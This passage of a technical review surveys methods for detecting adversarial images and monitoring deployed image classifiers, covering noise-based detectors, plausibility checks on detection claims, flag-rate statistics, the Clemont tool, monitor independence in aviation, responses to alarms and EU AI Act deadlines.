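| Smallest overall change (Carlini–Wagner) | 94% | 98% | 100% |
| Fewest changed pixels (Carlini–Wagner) | 19% | 98% | 98% |

The median filter detects attacks on a few pixels because it replaces isolated extreme values with their neighbours' values, while reducing the number of brightness levels leaves these large changes in place. Neither does well against the one-step attack. Six of the eleven attacks in the CIFAR-10 average were variants of the Carlini–Wagner method, and the detector caught at least 98% of each. The average would have been much lower if it had included more of the stepwise attacks.

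### Reading the scores after adding noise

Counting label changes can miss an attack even when noise weakens it. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (*The Odds are Odd*, 2019) found that adding random noise to an attacked image raised the true class's probability faster than any other class's, but usually not enough to make it the highest, so the label stayed wrong. Their detector measures which class gains probability relative to the predicted one.

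In an invented example, a classifier labels an attacked photograph of a cat "dog", with logits of 6.0 for "dog", 4.5 for "cat" and 1.0 for "ship". With noise added, the average logits are 5.2, 4.9 and 1.1. The label is still "dog", so label stability is perfect. But the lead of "dog" has shrunk by 1.2 over "cat" and by 0.9 over "ship".

Noise makes a network less certain, so some gain is normal. The detector compares each gain with the mean gain for that pair of classes on clean images. Suppose the mean gain on "dog" is 0.2 for "cat", with a standard deviation of 0.25, and 0.5 for "ship", with a standard deviation of 0.4. A gain of 1.2 for "cat" is then 4 standard deviations above the mean, while a gain of 0.9 for "ship" is only 1 above. If 4 exceeds the threshold for "cat" and "dog", the detector flags the image and gives "cat" as the most likely true class.

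On CIFAR-10, this method detected 99.1% of PGD attacks on the most accurate network, with 0.2% false alarms. On five ImageNet networks, it detected at least 99.6%, with at most 1.9% false alarms. A second model trained on these gains also corrected most of the labels. It raised the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on attacked images from 2.6% to 92.7% and lowered its accuracy on clean images by 0.2 percentage points.

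Roth and colleagues cite a detection rate of 55% for feature squeezing against PGD on CIFAR-10, but that figure comes from a different network. Feature squeezing did better against one Carlini–Wagner attack, detecting 100% compared with 91.6%.

These results seem to conflict with the poor performance of Kalita and Singh's noise operator on the same kind of attack. Their operator probably did worse partly because their score uses only the label and the highest confidence, which can stay almost constant while the true class's confidence gets closer to the wrong class's. The size of the noise and the calibration for each pair of classes may also matter.

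The attacked images were farther from the nearest decision boundary than clean images, with an average distance of 0.37 compared with 0.27. This differs from Liu and colleagues' results on handwritten digits, so a short distance to the boundary is not a reliable sign of an attack.

### Large random noise and small directed steps

A classifier normally gives a clean image the same label after a lot of random noise, but not after a tiny change in the worst direction, as Fawzi and colleagues' geometry predicts. In *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019) used this difference to build a detector with two conditions.

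1. Add random noise and measure how much the class probabilities change. A large change is suspicious.
2. Move the image in small steps, each in the direction that most helps another class, and count the steps until the label changes. A large number of steps is suspicious.

An attacked image just across a boundary tends to fail the first condition because noise easily moves it back, while one far past the boundary tends to fail the second. The detector flags an image that fails either condition. This is close to combining a robustness test with a stability test, except that the second condition reverses the usual interpretation by treating a label's resistance to small directed changes as evidence of an attack.

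The table shows detection rates on ImageNet at a 5% false alarm rate, again for attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. The limit is the largest change allowed to any pixel value, where values range from 0 to 1.

| Attack and limit | Feature squeezing | Noise and directed steps |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 0.03 | 66.9% | 97.6% |
| Carlini–Wagner, 0.03 | 30.4% | 98.1% |
| PGD, 0.1 | 57.2% | 89.6% |
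| Carlini–Wagner, 0.1 | 1.4% | 57.0% |

Both detectors monitored the same network, so this comparison is fairer than the one between feature squeezing and Roth's method. But the new detector took about five seconds per clean image, nearly all of it to count steps, while the noise condition took less than a tenth of a second. The new detector also needs access to the network's weights to calculate the direction of each step.

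The method assumes that clean images tolerate noise and lie close to the decision boundary. Both assumptions hold less well for CIFAR-10. Its network tolerated noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01, compared with 0.1 for the ImageNet network, and its smaller images lie relatively further from the boundary. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend the detector only where both assumptions hold.

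Detectors of this family are still in use. *AEGIS* (2026), a paper on attacks against vision sensors, counts feature squeezing and flip analysis among them and criticises most such detectors for relying on only a few measures of instability. Other approaches do comparably well without perturbing the input. A detector in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reached an AUROC of 0.982 against PGD and 0.880 against the one-step attack on a CIFAR-10 network, though the network and attack settings differ from Kalita and Singh's.

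### Checking whether a detection claim is plausible

Attackers who know how a detector works have evaded many of these methods, including the consistency score, though few of their attacks on the consistency score still changed the label. *GraphRectify* (2026) therefore treats tests against such attackers as necessary for any detector.

There was reason to doubt some of the original claims even without a new attack. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a detector that works against every attack up to a distance ε can be turned into a classifier that gives the right label against every attack up to ε/2.

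1. Suppose the detector accepts a clean image x with the right label, and either rejects or correctly labels every image within ε of x.
2. An attacker moves x by at most ε/2. If the detector accepts the result, its label is right.
3. If the detector rejects the result, search all images within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts. The search must succeed, because x itself is one of them.
4. Whatever image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so its label is right too.

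The search is far too slow for a real neural network, but the theorem is still useful for judging detection claims because researchers know much more about how robust classifiers can be than about how robust detectors can be. If a detection claim implies a classifier far more robust than any known one, either the detector is a major breakthrough or the claim is wrong.

Tramèr converted published results into a minimum claimed accuracy by subtracting the false alarm rate, the rate of missed attacks and the ordinary error rate from 100%. One CIFAR-10 detector had rates of 20%, 19% and 5%, which leaves 56% for attacks up to a Euclidean distance of 4. This implies a classifier with 56% accuracy for attacks up to distance 2, where the best known classifier had 10%. The results for 12 of 14 detectors implied a classifier better than any known at the time. The next table gives the figures for the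 three methods described above.

| Detector | Images and largest attack | Implied accuracy at half that size | Best known classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, Euclidean distance 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | at least 66% | 79% |
| Yu and colleagues | ImageNet, 26/255 per pixel | at least 7% | 5% |

Roth's method is one of the two exceptions, and Yu's exceeds the benchmark only slightly. The figures for both appear to come from harder tests in the papers than the ones that produced the high detection rates above. Passing this check shows only that a detector's claim could be true without a breakthrough, not that the detector works.

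The comparison also needs a false alarm rate and a miss rate at the same threshold. An AUROC such as Kalita and Singh's 0.83 includes neither, so the comparison can't be applied to that result.

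## Judging the deployed model and acting on alarms

A single flagged prediction may just reflect a hard input, but a rise in the share of flagged predictions may mean that the model no longer suits the conditions it operates in. To detect such a rise, a monitor has to combine its results for individual predictions into statistics about the model.

### Averages, classes and groups

The simplest measure is the flag rate over a window such as the last 10,000 predictions. In a hypothetical example, a change in lighting makes a weld classifier's "cracked" predictions fragile.

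| Predicted class | Predictions per window | Flagged before the change | Flagged after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| sound | 9,000 | 180 (2%) | 180 (2%) |
| porous | 800 | 24 (3%) | 24 (3%) |
| cracked | 200 | 4 (2%) | 80 (40%) |
| all | 10,000 | 208 (2.1%) | 284 (2.8%) |

An alarm set at an overall rate of 3% would not go off, although the rate for "cracked" has risen twentyfold.

A separate limit for each class would catch this, but the rates of small classes are noisy. At a flag rate of 2%, a window of 200 predictions contains four flags on average, and fewer than 1% of windows contain ten or more. A limit of ten flags would rarely cause a false alarm and would catch the 80 flags in the example, but it would miss a rise to 5% in almost half of all windows. A longer window reduces the noise but delays the alarm. These figures assume that predictions are independent, which is doubtful if fifty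 photographs in a row were taken through the same dirty lens.

The monitor can also group predictions by camera, supplier or time of day and report the worst group. With many groups, one will often look bad by chance. If each of 50 groups has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 40%. Lowering each group's chance to 0.02% reduces the overall chance to about 1%, but the monitor then misses smaller changes.

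Per-class flag rates have a further weakness in operation, because the monitor has only the predicted label. A cracked weld labelled "sound" counts towards the rate for "sound". If the model stops recognising most cracks, the flag rate for "cracked" can look normal while the number of "cracked" predictions falls. How often the model predicts each class is therefore worth tracking, though a fall in "cracked" predictions may also mean that the welds have improved. Someone has to inspect a sample of welds to find out which.

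Kalita and Singh deliberately produced this kind of failure. They removed 98% of the bird and cat images from the CIFAR-10 training data and trained a new last layer. The network then recognised only 9% of the birds and cats in a balanced test set, but it still classified 74.9% of the whole set correctly because its accuracy on the other eight classes averaged about 91%. Label stability on birds and cats was 0.82, compared with 0.87 after training on all the images. A monitor using stability alone would hardly have detected the failure, even if it had access to the true classes.

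### Scores for a class and bounds on the error

RoMA estimates how robust a classifier is around one input. *gRoMA* (2023) describes a tool that combines such local estimates into one robustness score for a whole class, with a bound on the statistical error.

Hoeffding's inequality bounds such an error when the score is an average over n randomly chosen inputs. With 95% confidence, the average lies within √(ln 40 / 2n) of its true value, which is 0.14 for 100 inputs, 0.10 for 200 and 0.04 for 1,000. The 200 "cracked" predictions in one window would therefore be too few for this bound to distinguish a flip rate of 2% from one of 10%.

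This kind of bound covers only sampling error. If RoMA's assumption of a normal distribution fails, the local estimates can all be wrong in the same direction, and averaging them does not correct that. The score also applies only to the kind of inputs the tool sampled, and its developers left tests with other input distributions to future work.

Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, bound the model's error instead of its flip rate. For classifiers, they measure error with the Brier score. The score for one input is half the sum of the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the true answer (1 for the correct class and 0 for the others), and these scores are averaged over all inputs. If a model gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the first is correct, the score for that input is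 (0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01)/2, or 0.07. Scores range from 0 for a perfect prediction to 1 for a completely wrong one.

The method has three steps and needs no access to the inside of the network.

1. Add Gaussian noise to the numeric features of a labelled test set, with a size σ measured in standard deviations of each feature.
2. Calculate the Brier score on the noisy inputs.
3. Repeat this with new noise and find the value that the score stays at or below with 95% probability.

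The table shows how much noise doubles this bound relative to the error without noise, according to curves Levene and Harris fitted to their results.

| Network | Accuracy | Brier score without noise | Noise that doubles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 85% | 0.106 | more than 1.0 |
| Breast cancer | 97% | 0.020 | 0.30 |
| Handwritten digits | 98% | 0.014 | 0.15 |

The heart-disease network looks the most robust by this measure, partly because its error is already high. At a noise level of 0.15, its bound is about 0.12, and the digit network's is about 0.03. An operator who wants few errors should therefore compare the bounds rather than how fast they grow.

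The bound requires true labels, so developers have to calculate it before deployment. Its 95% refers to new noise on the same test set, not to new data, so the bound gives no guarantee after a distribution shift. Levene and Harris also define a version without labels, the average squared difference between the outputs with and without noise. A monitor could calculate this version during operation, but like label stability, it measures only how consistent the model's outputs are.

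### Estimating accuracy without labels

Operators most want to know the model's current accuracy. One method, average thresholded confidence, estimates it without new labels. Suppose a classifier is right on 865 of 1,000 labelled images. The designer sets a threshold that the classifier's confidence exceeds on exactly 865 of those images. If its confidence exceeds that threshold on only 700 of the next 1,000 unlabelled images, the estimated accuracy is 70%.

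Kalita and Singh tried the method on artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images, first with softmax confidence and then with the consistency score instead. They also built an alarm for distribution shift, setting its threshold on some kinds of corruption and testing it on others. The alarm's balanced accuracy is the average of the share of shifted cases it detects and the share of unshifted cases it correctly leaves unflagged, so guessing gives 0.5.

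| Signal | Average error of the accuracy estimate | Balanced accuracy of the shift alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.049 | 0.94 |
| Logit margin | not reported | 0.91 |
| Label stability | not reported | 0.76 |
| Consistency score | 0.124 | 0.72 |

The estimate from the consistency score was off by 12 percentage points on average, while using the average confidence as the estimate gave an error of 9.1 points. An alarm with a balanced accuracy of 0.72 might detect 72% of shifts and give a false alarm in 28% of normal periods, which few operators would tolerate for long.

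Requiring a minimum average consistency would not help much either. All 28 of Kalita and Singh's main combinations of network and image set scored above 0.91, including retinal networks that misclassified more than a third of scans. When the researchers ranked thirteen networks, accuracy on clean images predicted accuracy on corrupted ones almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.99), and consistency added almost nothing to the prediction.

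These results favour using the model's confidence to estimate accuracy when images are degraded in ordinary ways. They don't cover attacks, which can raise the model's confidence in wrong labels and would make the estimate too high.

### Stable but wrong on retinal scans

Kalita and Singh summarise a model by its consistency-accuracy gap, its accuracy minus its average consistency score. The gap equals the model's average instability (one minus the consistency score) minus its error rate, so a large negative gap means that many predictions are wrong but stable. Calculating the gap requires labelled data.

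The gap was largest on the retinal scans. The four convolutional networks were right on 62% to 65% of the scans and kept 91% to 93% of their labels under perturbation. ResNet-18, for example, had an accuracy of 0.629 and an average consistency of 0.930, a gap of −0.301. On the other image sets, the four networks' gaps were between −0.013 and −0.070.

One possible cause was that the networks had learned their features from ordinary photographs, and only a new last layer had been trained on retinal scans. The researchers tested this by training ResNet-18 in other ways.

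| Training on retinal scans | Accuracy | Label stability | Gap on test scans | Gap on validation scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 0.629 | 0.913 | −0.301 | −0.128 |
| Whole network, starting from photographs | 0.742 | 0.877 | −0.156 | −0.021 |
| Whole network, no photographs at all | 0.753 | 0.953 | −0.206 | −0.078 |

More training helped, but the network that had never used photographs still had a large gap. Midway through training, at an accuracy of 0.620, its gap was −0.331, slightly worse than the −0.308 of the comparable network with features from photographs. Unsuitable features therefore can't be the whole explanation.

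The gap is much smaller on the validation scans than on the test scans, and only the validation scans have the same class frequencies as the training scans. This suggests that the shortage of drusen scans in training is another cause.

A designer who knows the new class frequencies can correct for them by adding ln(new frequency / training frequency) to each class's logit. The next table applies this correction to the invented scan that the classifier labelled "normal" in the first worked example.

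| Class | Share in training | Share in the test | Correction | Logit before | Logit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47.2% | 25% | −0.64 | 2.6 | 1.96 |
| Drusen | 8.0% | 25% | +1.14 | 2.1 | 3.24 |
| Diabetic macular oedema | 10.5% | 25% | +0.87 | 0.4 | 1.27 |
| Choroidal neovascularisation | 34.4% | 25% | −0.32 | −0.5 | −0.82 |

The label changes from "normal" to "drusen", although the scan and the network are the same.

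Across all the convolutional networks and training methods, the correction reduced the average gap from −0.264 to −0.162, or by about 40%, and raised the share of drusen scans recognised from 14% to 53%. But a clinic rarely knows how common each disease is among its current patients, so Kalita and Singh also estimated the frequencies from the unlabelled scans with expectation-maximisation. This method starts from the training frequencies, corrects the predictions, uses the average corrected probability of each class as its new frequency, and repeats until the frequencies settle. With these estimates, the correction reduced the gap only to −0.224, or by about 15%, probably in part because the method relies on accurate probabilities, which these networks did not produce.

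The researchers don't explain the rest of the gap. Class frequencies aren't its only cause, since the networks with a new last layer also had gaps of about −0.10 to −0.13 on the validation scans. The correction worked better in the experiment with few birds and cats, where the researchers had changed only the class frequencies. The gap had grown from −0.060 to −0.175, and the correction brought it back to −0.083.

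Kalita and Singh recommend checking the class frequencies and the accuracy on each class when the gap is large and negative. They advise against using the gap as a measure of reliability, and it did not predict how much accuracy fell under distribution shift.

### Searching past decisions with Clemont

Clemont, the tool described in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, compares each new decision with past ones instead of perturbing the input. The designer sets a distance ε, and Clemont reports every earlier input that lies within ε of the new one but received a different output.

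Comparing each new input with all earlier ones takes time proportional to the number of past decisions times the number of features. An index speeds up the search, but most indexes have to be rebuilt whenever an entry is added, so Clemont keeps two stores.

1. It searches the index of older decisions.
2. It compares the new input directly with recent decisions that are not yet in the index.
3. It reports all close inputs with a different output and adds the new decision to the recent ones.
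4. When the recent store reaches a set size, it moves the contents to the older store and rebuilds the index.

Another version divides the input space into boxes of width ε and compares the new input only with inputs in the same or neighbouring boxes. If distance is the largest difference in any one feature, Clemont can also split the features among several processors, because two inputs are close only if they are close in every feature.

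The search doesn't run the classifier, so its speed does not depend on the size of the network. For images with about 150,000 values, it took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per decision on machines with 256 gigabytes of memory.

The researchers tested Clemont on streams that included attacked images. The table gives the share of inputs with a violation. The paper labels these figures percentages, but they make sense only as fractions, since an unprotected network would not withstand more than 99% of such attacks.

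| Images | Weakest network tested | Most robust network tested |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.948 | 0.196 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.344 | 0.316 |
| ImageNet | 0.767 | 0.186 |

Training for robustness reduced the number of violations, but the best networks still had many. The rates would probably be much lower in ordinary use, because two independent photographs rarely match in every pixel as closely as an attacked image matches its original. Clemont is likely to find more violations in tabular data with few features. On COMPAS, a dataset about the risk of reoffending, violations affected 1.8% of people with one baseline model and 55.4% with another.

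The researchers also compared photographs by content, using distances between embeddings from a separate image model. With this measure, stronger corruption led to fewer violations in most cases. They suspect that heavily corrupted images were no longer close enough to their originals to count. A fall in the violation rate can therefore mean that conditions have got worse.

If two close inputs have the same true class but different labels, at least one label is wrong, though Clemont can't determine which. Clemont doesn't detect the error if the model makes the same mistake on both inputs. The researchers prove that a run without violations does not establish that the model is robust, since the inputs that would expose a weakness may not have occurred.

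### Three timescales and five principles

In a well-designed system, one wrong prediction should not cause an accident by itself. Kaakai and Raffi argue that a run of errors is more dangerous because it leaves more time for another part of the system to fail. They propose monitoring on three timescales.

| Timescale | What the monitor looks for | Possible use with a perturbation check |
|---|---|---|
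| Present | A result outside the permitted limits | A prediction that fails the test |
| Near past | A pattern over several steps, such as an output that keeps switching | A high flag rate over the last hour |
| Near future | A trend that will soon cross a limit | A flag rate that rises steadily |

If the flag rate has risen from 2% to 5% in three hours and the limit is 8%, a straight-line forecast predicts that the rate will reach the limit in another three hours, so the operator has that long to act. Kaakai and Raffi tested only present-time monitoring, on the Renault welds, so they did not show whether combining the timescales helps.

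They also list five design principles, which come from industrial partners in a French research programme.

1. The monitor should detect all anomalies with as few false alarms as possible.
2. Its sophistication should match how critical the model's task is.
3. It should cope with complexity and limits on performance.
4. It should not share a dangerous cause of failure with the model.
5. It should not itself endanger the system's safety or security.

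### A monitor that shares the model's faults

A perturbation check does badly on the fourth principle because the monitor gets its evidence by running the model it is supposed to check. A gap in the training data, such as the shortage of drusen scans, therefore affects both the model and the monitor. Running the copies on a separate computer would protect against a hardware fault but not against such a gap, since both computers would use the same weights.

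If a model is wrong on 1% of inputs and a monitor misses 10% of those errors, one input in 1,000 produces an undetected error. But if the 10% was measured on artificially disturbed images, the monitor might still miss 70% of the errors that come from gaps in the training data. If all the model's errors were of that kind, seven inputs in 1,000 would produce an undetected error.

An attacker can also exploit the shared model. Kalita and Singh designed an attack that pushes the network towards a wrong label and rewards images that keep their new label and confidence when the six operators are applied. They varied the weight on this second aim. The table shows the results on four CIFAR-10 networks when the attack could change each pixel by up to 4 brightness levels.

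| Weight on stability | Attacks that changed the label | AUROC of the consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 0.81 |
| 1 | 70% | 0.67 |
| 5 | 6% | 0.09 |

At the highest weight, the attacked images were more stable than clean ones, but few of them still fooled the network. Kalita and Singh conclude that this attacker can rarely fool the network and keep the image stable at the same time. But in the middle row, 70% of the attacks changed the label, and a threshold with 5% false alarms would catch only about 15% of the attacked images if the scores followed normal distributions of equal width. Kalita and Singh did not try stronger attacks of this kind.

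Civil aviation has a formal version of the fourth principle. Each function has a development assurance level from A, the most rigorous, to E. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) describes a common arrangement in which a simple monitor at level A supervises a complex function at level C. For an AI function, this arrangement requires the monitor to detect all of the function's failures under all operating conditions, and none of those failures can be able to make the monitor fail.

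Fenn and colleagues warn against letting the monitor share the AI function's input preparation. Either both would have the same assurance level, which defeats the purpose of the monitor, or the developers would have to raise the whole function to the monitor's level at much greater cost. The objection applies even more strongly to a perturbation check, because it shares the entire model. On this reasoning, the check could serve as an extra source of warnings but not as the level A monitor.

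Monitors that are more independent of the classifier have weaknesses too. A brightness limit like Renault's doesn't use the classifier, but it depends on the same camera and can't detect a misread weld in good light. Fenn and colleagues discuss a separate sensor that checks the viewing conditions, which helps only if the designers know which conditions make the model fail. A second classifier trained on different data is another option, but both datasets could have the same gaps. Combining a perturbation check with one of these monitors makes sense because they are likely to miss different errors.

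### Responding to an alarm

After an alarm, the controller has to produce what Kaakai and Raffi call a "safe output". What counts as safe depends on the system.

After an alarm, the system can switch to a fallback, a simpler function that engineers can verify by ordinary means. Fenn and colleagues point out that the fallback may perform less well than the model, so designers need to know how often the system will use it. With a 10% false alarm rate, the fallback would handle at least a tenth of ordinary cases. The switch can also be hazardous if it comes too late or changes the system's behaviour abruptly.

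Some systems can replace a doubtful output with a cautious one. If a car's estimate of how slippery the road is is uncertain, the car can assume the worst case and brake earlier. A factory can treat a weld as "not compliant" when its classification is doubtful. Fenn and colleagues note that this works only if engineers can independently establish a safe worst-case value and the uncertainty estimate is reliable. This approach does not protect against stable, confident errors.

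The system can also pass the case to a person. Before Renault introduced its classifier, an inspector looked at every weld. Almost all of the welds were good, so Kaakai and Raffi expected the inspector's attention to drop. A queue in which three out of four alarms are false could have the same effect. Mixing in some cases with known answers would show whether the reviewers are still catching errors.

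Logging is useful whatever the system's immediate response. Kaakai and Raffi want the system to collect operational data continuously, so that a slower analysis can check for drift and adjust the monitor's settings. For a perturbation check, a useful record would contain the original input, the operators and their strengths, the random seed, all labels and confidences, the verdict and what the system did, so that someone can repeat the test exactly.

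The log should also include some predictions that the monitor accepted, and a person should label a random sample of them. In the earlier example with a 5% error rate, the monitor flagged 125 of 1,000 predictions, including 30 of the 50 errors. Reviewers who look only at flagged cases would miss the other 20. A random sample of 100 accepted predictions would contain about two errors on average, so even a rough estimate of the miss rate requires a few hundred labels.

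An alarm about the whole model needs a different response, because reviewing individual cases does not remove the cause. The operator can first check the sensor and compare how often the model predicts each class now with how often it usually does. Labelling a fresh sample then shows whether accuracy has fallen, and for which classes. Depending on the result, the operator can repair the sensor, correct for new class frequencies, restrict the model to conditions it can handle, or take it out of service until it is retrained.

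### What the rules require

Neither European aviation guidance nor the EU's AI Act prescribes a perturbation check. The EASA concept paper that defines stability and robustness is not binding. It sets out a first group of objectives for machine learning in aviation and states that they are not yet "definitive or detailed guidance". Until formal rules exist, companies can use the paper when they apply for approval.

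The AI Act is binding, but its main requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* that Article 15 requires such systems to be consistently and suitably accurate, robust and secure against cyberattacks. Providers that break their obligations risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after sale.

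The EU postponed these duties in 2026. They now take effect on 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems, and the remaining high-risk deadlines move to August 2028, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that the EU has only bought time.

A company preparing for these dates still has to decide which evidence of robustness to collect. Owotogbe and colleagues stress that this evidence holds only for the conditions tested and can go out of date when the data, the model or its surroundings change. Logs from a perturbation check could help the company notice when this has happened, if it also records the model's confidence and regularly labels a sample of the model's predictions.
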